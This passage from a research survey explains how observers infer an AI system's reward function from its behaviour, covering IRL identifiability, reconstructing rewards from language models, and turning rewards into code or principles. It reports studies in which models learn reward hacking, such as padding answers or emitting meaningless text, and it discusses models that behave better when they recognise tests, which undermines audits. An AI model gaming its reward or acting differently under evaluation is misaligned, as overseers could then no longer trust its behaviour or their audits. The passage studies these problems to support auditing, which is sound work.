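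None of the three models is robust to an error about the discount factor or about how the environment works. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown that, with either error, nearly any model of the agent can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. Skalse and Abate's companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. For instance, the arithmetic in the example with −36 and 41 also applies when an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 and the agent uses 0.9. However close the two discount factors are, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one on the scale from 0 to 1, which means the two rewards are almost unrelated.

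The danger seems real but smaller than the theorems allow, because they describe worst cases. The example needed a cost of 36 and a payment of 41 that almost cancel, and few real agents are likely to have rewards like that. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can be disastrous, but they point out that the proof depends on rewards very close to zero, which an observer could reasonably exclude. An observer with good grounds to expect simple rewards might get better guarantees. However, Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong models of human behaviour did lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduced them.

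Developers choose the discount factor in an AI system's training objective, which gives observers of the system information that observers of people lack. But the system may not have learned to weigh the future by that factor, just as it may not have learned to pursue the training reward.

### What several environments can pin down

An observer who can change the agent's circumstances can remove much of the ambiguity about its rewards. In the maze with squares x and y, Amin and Singh move the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route reveals that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

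Amin and Singh then ask what an experimenter could learn with complete control over where each action leads. The experimenter first pairs up the states in a knockout tournament. In each pair, the agent shows which state it prefers by staying in one or switching to the other. Repeating this among the winners identifies the best state, and a similar tournament among the losers identifies the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If it is indifferent at a 30% chance of the best state, the reward of the state being tested is 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

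An experimenter with complete control over an agent's world can recover its whole reward function, apart from its units, to any desired precision. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has such control, so they also tested a weaker experimenter who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of 1,300 variants of the standard method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

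Cao and colleagues show that two sets of observations can be enough to identify an agent's reward function, up to an added constant. The observer sees the agent act on the same reward, either under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. The result assumes a noisy agent that follows the maximum-entropy model, and an observer who knows how noisy it is.

The A and B example shows why. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's choices reveal that going is worth 0.4 more than quitting. Suppose that the observer can also watch a much less patient agent with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.4, and finds that going is worth 0.1 less than quitting. Write $r_{go}$, $r_{quit}$ and $r_B$ for the rewards for going, quitting and leaving B:

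$$r_{go} + 0.9\, r_B - r_{quit} = 0.4$$
$$r_{go} + 0.4\, r_B - r_{quit} = -0.1$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.5\, r_B = 0.5$, so the reward for leaving B is 1, and the reward for quitting is 0.5 higher than the reward for going. The shaped rewards of 1.8, 0.5 and −1 no longer fit, since they would make going worth 0.9 more than quitting for the impatient agent. The same constant could still be added to the rewards for both choices at A, but this wouldn't change any decision.

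This works well because 0.9 and 0.4 are far apart. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the observer would divide by 0.01 instead of 0.5. An error of 0.01 in measuring how much better one action is would then become an error of 1 in the reward for leaving B. Cao and colleagues similarly point out that environments must differ enough for the calculation to be stable.

The observer also has to know the agents' discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that with the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits all the agents, or exactly one does and it may be false. But when they had more than two agents with the same reward, only a small set of discount factors fitted, so in many applications the data could identify the discount factors and the reward together.

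Someone who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to identify the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will carry over to new environments, even when the data do not fully identify it, if the training environments differ from one another in the right way.

AI systems are unusually well suited to inferring rewards from behaviour across environments, because developers can run the same network in thousands of them, which nobody can do with a person. Brown and Young's maze agents are a modest example. But the results on this kind of inference all assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment. A language model that behaves better when it recognises a test breaks that assumption, or at least appears to. The observer must also assume something about how the agent plans, because no choice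 of environments can distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward.

### What the agent's internals might add

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest another source of evidence. In an appendix, they imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. The cards alone make that unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls rather than folds.

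She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she is behind. In this hand, the reward functions for money and love are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call.

Now suppose Alice is a computer program whose code people can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Her action is the same in both versions, but anyone who reads the code can see what she is after. Watching Alice play other hands might also reveal her goal, for example if she already knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who draw such conclusions about each other already rely on many shared assumptions.

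The code settles the question only if its variables mean what their names suggest. If a variable called "chance of winning" held something else, a reader who trusted the name would draw the wrong conclusion. A neural network's variables have no names, so researchers have to find out which activations track the chance of winning and whether the network acts to raise or lower it.

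## How is a reward function reconstructed from a trained language model?

Inverse reinforcement learning is in one respect better suited to language models than to people, because the observer knows exactly how the environment works and only the reward is unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a series of decisions. The state is the text so far, and each action produces the next state by adding a token (a word or part of one) to the end of that text.

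Researchers often simplify further by treating a whole answer as a single action. Potential shaping then has no intermediate states to act on, so it can only add the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt, which doesn't change which answer is better.

Developers can give the same prompts to the trained model and to a copy from before RLHF. The differences between their answers show what training changed, and a reconstructed reward function is an attempt to explain those differences. To test whether this works, researchers have trained models on known rewards and then tried to recover those rewards.

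### Separating old answers from new ones

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward for avoiding toxic language. They used two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and describe the method like this:

1. Train the model by reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier, so that less toxic text earns a higher reward.
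2. For each prompt, pair a non-toxic answer from the trained model with a toxic answer from the earlier copy.
3. Fit a *reward head*, a single layer on top of the earlier copy, that scores the trained model's answer higher.

The earlier copy turns each text $o$ into a list of numbers $h(o)$, and the head computes a weighted sum of them, $R(o) = w \cdot h(o) + b$. Only $w$ and $b$ change during the fit. The method is *max-margin*, which means it widens the gap between the two scores in each pair as far as possible, with an extra penalty for any pair in the wrong order.

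A toy version used sentences of the form "The [someone] is [adjective]". Before reinforcement learning, 151 of the model's 500 completions contained a toxic adjective, and afterwards none did. The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic adjectives fairly well, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40, so the two rewards put about 70% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

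Joselowitz and colleagues report inconsistent accuracies for the main experiment. They summarise them as up to 85% in predicting human preferences, but also give 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Their breakdown of the 500 test sentences implies lower figures for both. The smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic sentences but only half of the toxic ones, or 74.6% overall. The larger model's reward correctly classified 74.0% of the non-toxic sentences and 95.2% of the toxic ones, or 84.6% overall, which is probably where the 85% comes from.

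All of these figures measure agreement with people's labels. Agreement with the classifier used to train the model is a more relevant test, and the larger model's reward agreed with the classifier on 72.0% of the sentences. That is not much better than the 64.2% for a reward from a failed run, which rated every sentence as non-toxic and scored that high only because the classifier rated most of them as harmless.

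It is also unclear how much, if anything, the heads learned from the language models. Joselowitz and colleagues wanted to learn from "perfect demonstrations", and each round of fitting drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, exactly the number of labelled sentences in their training set. A head fitted to clean examples like these would learn to detect toxicity regardless of what the language model had learned.

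Joselowitz and colleagues then used the recovered rewards to train new models. For the 70M model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the true reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one. For the 410M model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the true reward and to 22.3% with the recovered one. The match for the 410M model is weak evidence, because even the true reward hardly changed that model.

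The method depends on reinforcement learning having changed the model's behavior. In the failed run, reinforcement learning had barely changed how toxic the model's answers were, so there was almost no difference from which to infer a reward. When Joselowitz and colleagues trained a new 70M model on the resulting reward, the probability of toxic output rose to 16.5%, higher than before any reinforcement learning.

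Even the successful runs did not produce a unique reward function. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the 70M model, eight of these classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently, with some mostly penalizing toxic text and others mostly rewarding harmless text. They regard this as a strength because a developer can choose the one that suits the task, but it is a weakness for an auditor because choosing the one they prefer reveals nothing about the model.

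### Inferring a range of rewards

Several of the same researchers went on to treat the ambiguity as something to measure. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, again use a weighted sum of text features, $R_\theta(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$, but infer a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$ instead of a single best set. They start by assuming that every weight is probably near zero, then update on pairs consisting of an answer $o^+$ from the trained model and an answer $o^-$ from the original. The update treats each pair as a noisy preference:

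$$P(o^+ \text{ preferred to } o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(R_\theta(o^+) - R_\theta(o^-))}}$$

With $\alpha$ set to 1, a reward that scores $o^+$ one point higher gives a 73% probability that $o^+$ is preferred. Probability shifts toward the weights that make the observed pairs more likely.

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and use the distribution over weights from each round as the starting point for the next. They measure the distribution's spread by the log-determinant of its covariance, which falls as the range of plausible weights shrinks. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 after a single round with all the pairs. The reward was no better at ranking pairs, with an accuracy of 75.2% after five rounds and 76.0% after the single round.

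The drop looks enormous because it adds up small changes in many weights. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in that model's embeddings, the typical uncertainty about a weight fell by only about 16%. In exact Bayesian inference, five rounds give the same answer as one round with the same pairs, so the gain must come from extra data or from approximations in the calculation. The range narrows only among weighted sums of these features, so the method can assign high confidence to a wrong reward if the true one has another form.

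The distribution is more useful as a warning system. For any text, an auditor can calculate how much the plausible rewards disagree:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the remaining uncertainty about weight $i$. Texts with unusual features get a high variance, so the auditor knows not to rely on the inferred reward for those texts. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. Such a high correlation is unsurprising, because they centre the features on the training average, which makes the variance in this formula grow with distance almost automatically.

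A better test was to insert irrelevant keywords into some prompts and check whether variance was higher for the affected answers. Variance identified them with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen affected answer scores higher than an unaffected one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A toxicity classifier scored only 0.55 to 0.58 on the same answers. High variance is therefore a reasonable ground for distrusting the reward, though the reward can still be wrong when variance is low.

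When Bou and colleagues trained the original Llama model on the reward from the first round, the model learned *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It completed one prompt with just "Edit. And", which contains no toxic words but is also meaningless. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Retraining is a demanding test of a reward because reinforcement learning pushes the model toward answers that the reward overrates, and a sample of ordinary answers may not include any.

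### The reward as a ratio of two policies

So far, nothing explains why a reward that separates new answers from old ones should resemble the reward used in training. The mathematics of RLHF supplies a reason. For each prompt $x$, RLHF looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

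The answer is $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (It works in the opposite direction from the $\beta$ of Boltzmann rationality, since a larger value here means a weaker response to reward.) The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over answers from $\pi$, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. Now define a new policy by multiplying the old probability of each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$:

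$$\pi_E(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the quantity that RLHF maximises turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E)$$

The choice of $\pi$ affects only the second term, which is at its best when $\pi$ equals $\pi_E$. Ideal training therefore reweights the old policy by $e^{R/\beta}$, and taking logarithms gives the reward:

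$$R(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the constant for each prompt, and it cancels out in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used this relation to train language models on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

Suppose that a model gives two answers to a question equally often, and after training it gives them 80% and 20% of the time. Their rewards differ by

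$$\beta \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} - \beta \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = \beta \ln 4$$

This is 1.39 if $\beta$ is 1, but 0.14 if $\beta$ is 0.1. A strong preference under a heavy penalty produces the same behaviour as a weak preference under a light one, so an auditor who doesn't know $\beta$ can recover the reward only up to scale.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the old policy had already given the answers 80% and 20% of the time, the reward difference would be zero, even though the model favours one answer four to one. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the reward can also be written without an old policy, as $\beta \ln \pi(y|x)$, which would make the difference $\beta \ln 4$ again. The ratio to an old policy measures what training added and leaves out preferences the model had already picked up from its original training text.

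All this assumes that developers ran the training they describe and that it reached its optimum. Records of the training can be wrong. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a model trained on Connect Four and found that its updates did not follow the declared rule.

### Learning the ratio from samples

Anyone who can see both models' token probabilities can compute the ratio directly. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) defines an answer's reward as the sum, over its tokens, of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. This gives each answer a score but doesn't explain it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead use only samples from the two models to train a separate reward network, whose parts they can then examine.

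For each prompt, they put one answer from the trained model among four from the old model, and the network has to pick out the new one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that answer $y_i$ is the new one is proportional to $\pi_E(y_i|x)/\pi_0(y_i|x)$, which is $e^{R/\beta}$ divided by $Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ is the same for all five answers, it cancels:

$$P(y_i \text{ is the new answer}) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

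Beigi and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of this formula, so their network learns $R/\beta$ rather than $R$. The *contrastive loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the new answer. If the network scores the new answer 2 and the other four 0, the new answer's probability is 65% and the loss is 0.43. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of new answers relative to old ones.

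The team tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. Their summary reports a correlation of 0.89 with the true reward, which is the best of the five results. The others range from 0.81 to 0.88. The reconstructed and true rewards agreed on which of two answers was better 84% to 88% of the time. The rewards were recovered much better than in the toxicity experiments, though this took about 50,000 prompts with answers from both models.

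Beigi and colleagues also trained the old model on each reconstructed reward. GPT-4, as judge, chose the resulting model's answers over those of the originally trained model 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Simple imitation of the trained model's answers scored 38.5% in a similar comparison. Direct preference optimisation did slightly better than the reconstructed reward, but it doesn't produce a separate reward network to inspect.

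### Finding and removing reward hacking

The reward network's last step is a weighted sum of its activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks those activations into features, so it also breaks the reward into a sum:

$$R(x,y) \approx \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and $\omega_i$ is how much each unit of activity adds to the reward. Beigi and colleagues call this a scorecard. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.5 and an activity of 2 adds 1 to the reward. However, the features belong to the auditor's reward network, and the audited language model may have nothing corresponding to them.

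To find the features exploited by reward hacking, the auditor collects answers already known to be hacked and calculates how much each feature contributes to their reward. The auditor treats a feature as suspicious if its contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. The comparison is needed because a feature for helpfulness, for example, might add a lot to almost every answer. In a model that had learned to pad its answers, this procedure identified 22 features. GPT-4o described the texts that activated them most, and the descriptions fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

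The suspicious part of the reward distinguished hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three test settings, while the original reward scored 0.68 to 0.72. Rules written for each setting also did worse, although measuring length alone reached 0.79 where length was the problem. Beigi and colleagues also say they identify hacking features with more than 90% precision, but they report detection results only as AUC and a related measure, which don't establish that figure.

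They offer four repairs, all of which train the language model further:

| Repair | What the training does | Gap between training reward and true quality | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Clean reward | Maximises the reward without the suspicious features | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Adversarial | Also subtracts points for those features | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Constrained | Maximises the clean reward while keeping the suspicious part below a ceiling | 0.45 | 8.8% |
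| Distillation | Imitates the model's own best answers, after filtering out hacked ones | 0.71 | 11.5% |

All four did better on these measures than five existing remedies, such as a stronger KL penalty or a fixed penalty for length. The adversarial repair also raised the refusal rate for truly harmful requests from 89.8% to 91.2%, so the model had not just become more permissive. Distillation was less effective but needed only about a quarter of the computing time.

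The repair's effect on the model's other abilities is less certain. Beigi and colleagues report a loss of no more than 3%, but they don't publish benchmark scores for the repaired models. The scores they do publish, for general knowledge and school mathematics, are for models they made by training the old model on each reconstructed reward. Those models scored within about half a percentage point of the originally trained ones.

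A more basic limitation, which Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the auditor must start with roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking. The method can identify which features contribute to a known fault and may catch further cases of it. It cannot find kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed, even though an explicit objective was supposed to help with that.

### Does the model pursue the reconstructed reward?

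By the derivation above, for any two language models $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ that can produce the same answers, $\pi_1$ is exactly the policy that RLHF would produce from $\pi_0$ with reward $R = \beta \ln(\pi_1/\pi_0)$. This is true however the two models were trained. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) accordingly defines an implicit reward "from any policy".

Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate a novelist's letters, without using any reward. The log ratio of the new model's probabilities to the original's gives a reward for sounding like the novelist, and the new model is optimal for it. Swapping the two models reverses the sign, which makes the original model optimal for a reward for not sounding like the novelist. But the original model was never trained to avoid the novelist's style, so it would be wrong to conclude that it was trying to.

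*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that, assuming the training text is close to ideal behaviour, any model trained only to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which one can calculate from its outputs without a second model. If every language model has such a reward function, having one doesn't distinguish models that have goals from those that don't.

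A trained model is optimal for its log-ratio reward by construction, so a good fit is no evidence that the model represents that reward or uses it when choosing words. Beigi and colleagues' experiments support some narrower claims that could have been false: a fairly small network can learn the change in behaviour from samples, the result resembles the reward that caused the change, and a modest number of features account for some known faults. They ask only for a reward that explains the change and helps to repair it. The repairs don't show that the model represented the old reward, because we would expect further training on a different reward to change its behaviour either way.

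Bou and colleagues present their method as a way to verify what language models "are truly trying to achieve". But all three of their experiments score a reconstruction by how well it matches the training reward, which makes sense only if the model learned to pursue that reward. Auditors most need the method when the model learned to pursue something else. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the right and ignored the coin, so a high correlation with the coin reward would be a sign that the reconstruction had failed. None of the three experiments includes a language model that had learned the wrong aim from a known reward.

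The reconstruction also covers only the kinds of prompts that the auditor tries. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is a particular problem with models that recognise tests. A log-ratio reward can depend on the prompt, so in principle it could capture good behaviour in tests and bad behaviour elsewhere. But if every prompt looked like a test to the model, the auditor would recover only the reward for tests, and that reward could fit all the data perfectly.

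## How can a recovered reward be turned into rules, code or sentences?

A reward function recovered from an AI system is often another neural network, so the overseer then has a second system that nobody can read. Beigi and colleagues needed a sparse autoencoder and descriptions from GPT-4o to turn their recovered reward into a scorecard. Other researchers have tried to simplify the reward, or to write it from the start as a program, a list of principles or a few weights on named features.

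Rules, code and sentences are easier to read than a network, but they can still be wrong. The risk is greater when a language model writes them, because language models are good at producing plausible goals even without supporting evidence.

### Inspecting and simplifying reward networks

In an early study, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid game, where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. They computed how strongly each pixel affected the network's output and found that the picture from before the agent's move had little effect. But the true reward depends on where the block was, which only that picture shows. They guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which gives 1 if no goal block is visible after the move and 0 if one is.

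Tests on hand-made pictures supported the guess. When the researchers deleted the block, the network output almost 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block, it output almost 0 for an agent that had just covered the first.

Despite this apparently serious fault, agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one in a game with two goal blocks. They would fail in a game containing an object that destroys goal blocks, because the reward would lead them straight to it. Inspecting the reward therefore revealed an error but not whether it mattered. Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a large number doesn't affect behaviour, but swapping the rewards of the best two states changes it a lot while barely altering the outputs.

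*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) therefore proposed removing differences that don't matter before anyone inspects the reward. The method searches through all the potential-shaped versions of a reward for the simplest one, for example the one whose rewards are smallest on average. When Jenner and Gleave added complicated shaping to simple rewards in a ten-by-ten grid, the method recovered something close to the originals. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy, which suggests that they contained real errors and not just harmless shaping.

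The simplest equivalent reward can also mislead. The earlier agent can quit at A for 0.5, or go to B and then earn 1 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, potentials of 0.5 at A and 1 at B turn its rewards into 0.4 for going to B and zero for everything else. No equivalent reward has a smaller total, and the agent's choices are the same. But anyone who read this simplified reward would conclude that the agent wants to be at B, when the original reward was for leaving B.

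### Writing the reward as a program

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, avoid the unreadable network by having a language model write the reward function in Python. The evidence is a set of expert trajectories, which are recordings of an agent doing the task well, and a set of other trajectories, usually from an untrained agent. The method works like this:

1. The language model reads some of the trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs.
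2. Each program scores the recorded states, and its *fitness* is higher the better it separates expert states from the others.
3. The method picks programs to revise, favouring fitter ones. The language model sees a program's code along with states that it scored badly, and rewrites the code to correct them.
4. The fittest programs survive, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 100 rounds.
5. If necessary, the researchers train an agent on the best program and add its trajectories to the non-expert set, which exposes loopholes. Then the search starts again.

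The fitness of a reward program $r$ is

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a|s)}$$

$D_r(s)$ is the probability, implied by the program's reward, that state $s$ came from the expert, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the learning agent's policy gives to action $a$ in that state. If $\pi(a|s)$ is 0.5, a reward of 3 makes $D_r$ about 0.98 and a reward of −3 makes it about 0.09. A program does well when it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the rest.

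Here is a shortened version of a program that the search produced for BabyAI, a family of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball":

```python
def reward(agent, targets):
    if not targets:                      # no matching object in view
        return 0.0
    if cell_in_front(agent) in targets:  # facing the object
        return 100.0
    nearest = min(distance(agent, t) for t in targets)
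    return 1.0 / (1.0 + nearest)         # closer is better
```

An agent three squares from the ball gets 0.25. A reader can also check for loopholes, which nobody could do by looking at a network's weights. An agent that stood next to the ball without facing it would get 0.5 per step, or 50 points over a 100-step episode, so finishing the task for 100 points is better.

With eight expert trajectories per task, the programs ranked every expert state above every other state in held-out recordings from 20 BabyAI levels. Sapora and colleagues then trained new agents on the programs. On most levels, these agents succeeded about as often as agents trained on the true reward, or more often. They also usually beat agents trained with GAIL, an older neural-network method, even though GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories per task. When one reward covered many tasks, agents succeeded 92% of the time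 with GRACE, 95% with the true reward and 31% with GAIL.

But a perfect score on the recordings did not guarantee a good reward. On a new level, where the agent must open the door that matches a key, agents trained on the recovered program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward. On a level with two doors, the language model often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent should open them. For a sorting task, it sometimes proposed a reward for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. The recordings probably couldn't expose these mistakes because an untrained agent hardly ever opens two doors in the wrong order. Sapora and colleagues note that a single relevant counterexample would fix them, although someone would have to think of that counterexample first.

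GPT-4o wrote programs to recover the rewards of four walking and hopping robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Agents trained on these programs earned 77% to 97% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. The search took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. For Humanoid, the most complicated robot, GAIL did better with 200 trajectories, perhaps because the language model had trouble with long lists of numbers.

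The program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is easy to read, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. It adds points when feature 5 is positive, subtracts points when features 0 and 1 are positive, and includes comments such as "expert states are typically negative". It describes how the expert's feature values differ from a learner's, without mentioning hopping or moving forward.

The program for setting a timer on an Android phone is much more informative. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering correct digits, and 100 for the full time. According to one comment, entering the right digits counts as success even if the timer has not started, so anyone who wanted a running timer would see the problem at once. The Android programs also perfectly separated expert from non-expert recordings in the held-out set. This test was easy because most of the non-expert recordings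 came from other apps, such as the calculator, so a program that did little more than recognise the Clock app would have scored well. Sapora and colleagues also trained agents on three clock tasks in the AndroidWorld simulator, but they show the results only as a training curve.

### Writing preferences as principles

Code suits tasks in which success depends on positions and digits. It is hard to write a program that recognises a tactful answer, so researchers who study language models use sentences instead. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers during training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go in the opposite direction. They start with pairs of answers and a record of which one somebody preferred, and look for the constitution that best reproduces those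 choices:

1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
4. The method drops principles that rarely apply or that don't help, and ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The top few become the constitution.

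To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues give it to a language model and ask the model to judge pairs of answers that were not used to write it. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices in AlpacaEval, a set of people's choices between answers, so even a useless constitution would have passed. The researchers therefore reversed all the choices. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices, but with one written from 65 pairs it agreed with 66%. The constitution must have carried information about the reversed choices, since GPT-4o's own judgments mostly went against them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

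These constitutions describe a set of choices, not an AI system's aims. The method would work the same way if the choices came from a reward model or a recovered reward function instead of people, but it would still find only principles that correlate with the choices. Findeis and colleagues say they cannot show that anyone used those principles, and that several different constitutions may fit the choices equally well.

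Short principles also lose detail. When the team looked for biases, "select the response that is overly lengthy" applied to 97% of the pairs in Chatbot Arena, a large collection of users' choices, but predicted only 57% of them correctly. "Provides a numbered list format" applied to only 12% of the AlpacaEval pairs, but predicted 73% of those correctly. Preferences depend on how such considerations trade off in each case, and the list of principles leaves that out.

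Whoever applies the constitution has to decide what its principles mean and how to combine them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same principles in two ways, by giving the whole list to a language model and by taking a simple majority vote among the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73% of the pairs of answers. Language models also disagreed about what a principle meant. When two models both thought that a principle applied, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, whereas a model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Rewriting weak principles with the help of counterexamples raised the agreement between the two methods to 78%, but raised the accuracy of the language model's judgements by only about one percentage point, to 65.5%.

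Vague principles are hard to refute. "Choose the more helpful answer" fits nearly any set of ordinary human choices, because the language model that applies it can already predict fairly well what people like.

### Weights on a few named features

PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), describes every answer by eight numerical features chosen in advance: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from a language model, the length, and the shares of several topics. A simple classifier then learns to tell expert answers from the model's own. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that it came from an expert. The classifier also uses the squares and products of the features, so it has 44 weights, each for a named feature, square or product.

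PARED learns a reward from examples of good answers and trains a model on it, so it doesn't read the aims of an existing model, but the researchers could see a fault in the reward. In one experiment, they fitted the reward once and kept it fixed while training a small Qwen model. The weights on length were positive. For adult users, they were 2.57 on length (in units of 2,048 tokens) and 2.75 on its square. If we ignore the products of length with other features, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the odds that it counts as an expert's by about ten.

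The model's average answer grew by exactly that much during training. By the end, the classifier usually scored the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own. When Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the classifier to the model's latest answers, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. A language model judge picked the resulting model over the original in 86% of decided comparisons, compared with 58% for the model trained on the fixed reward.

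The length problem was easy to diagnose because length had its own weight. If the model had learned to flatter users, no weight would have been labelled "flattery", and the effect might have appeared under helpfulness. GRACE and inverse constitutional AI can introduce new concepts, which makes them more flexible but gives the language model more opportunity to make things up.

### Can people use the explanations?

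In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people work out what an agent is trying to do. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, and guessing would give 25% accuracy.

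| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most affect its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with it was close to chance. When they felt "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right 21% of the time. The forecast of rewards got the lowest rating but the second-best results, mainly because it helped people identify the agent trained to lose a life. That agent was the only one with a forecast of negative rewards, and people identified it about half the time.

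None of these explanations was a recovered reward function, and a statement such as "gets one point per dot" would presumably have done better. Some participants also found the survey confusing. But Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how often they were right, which is good evidence that people's own ratings are a poor test of an explanation.

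### Tests for a plausible but wrong statement

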